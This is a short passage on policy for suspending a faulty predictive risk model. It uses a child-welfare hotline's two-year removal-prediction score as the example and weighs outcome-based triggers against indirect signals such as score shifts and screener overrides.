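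Organisations could decide in advance when to suspend a model, such as when forecast errors exceed a certain level across a whole group of products. This works well when results arrive quickly. The Colorado hotline's model predicts removals from home within two years, so a rule based on outcomes could leave a faulty score in use for most of that time. An agency like this would have to act on indirect evidence, such as a sudden change in the distribution of scores or a cluster of overrides made for similar reasons. It could also limit the suspension to the affected families and let screeners decide those cases without a score.
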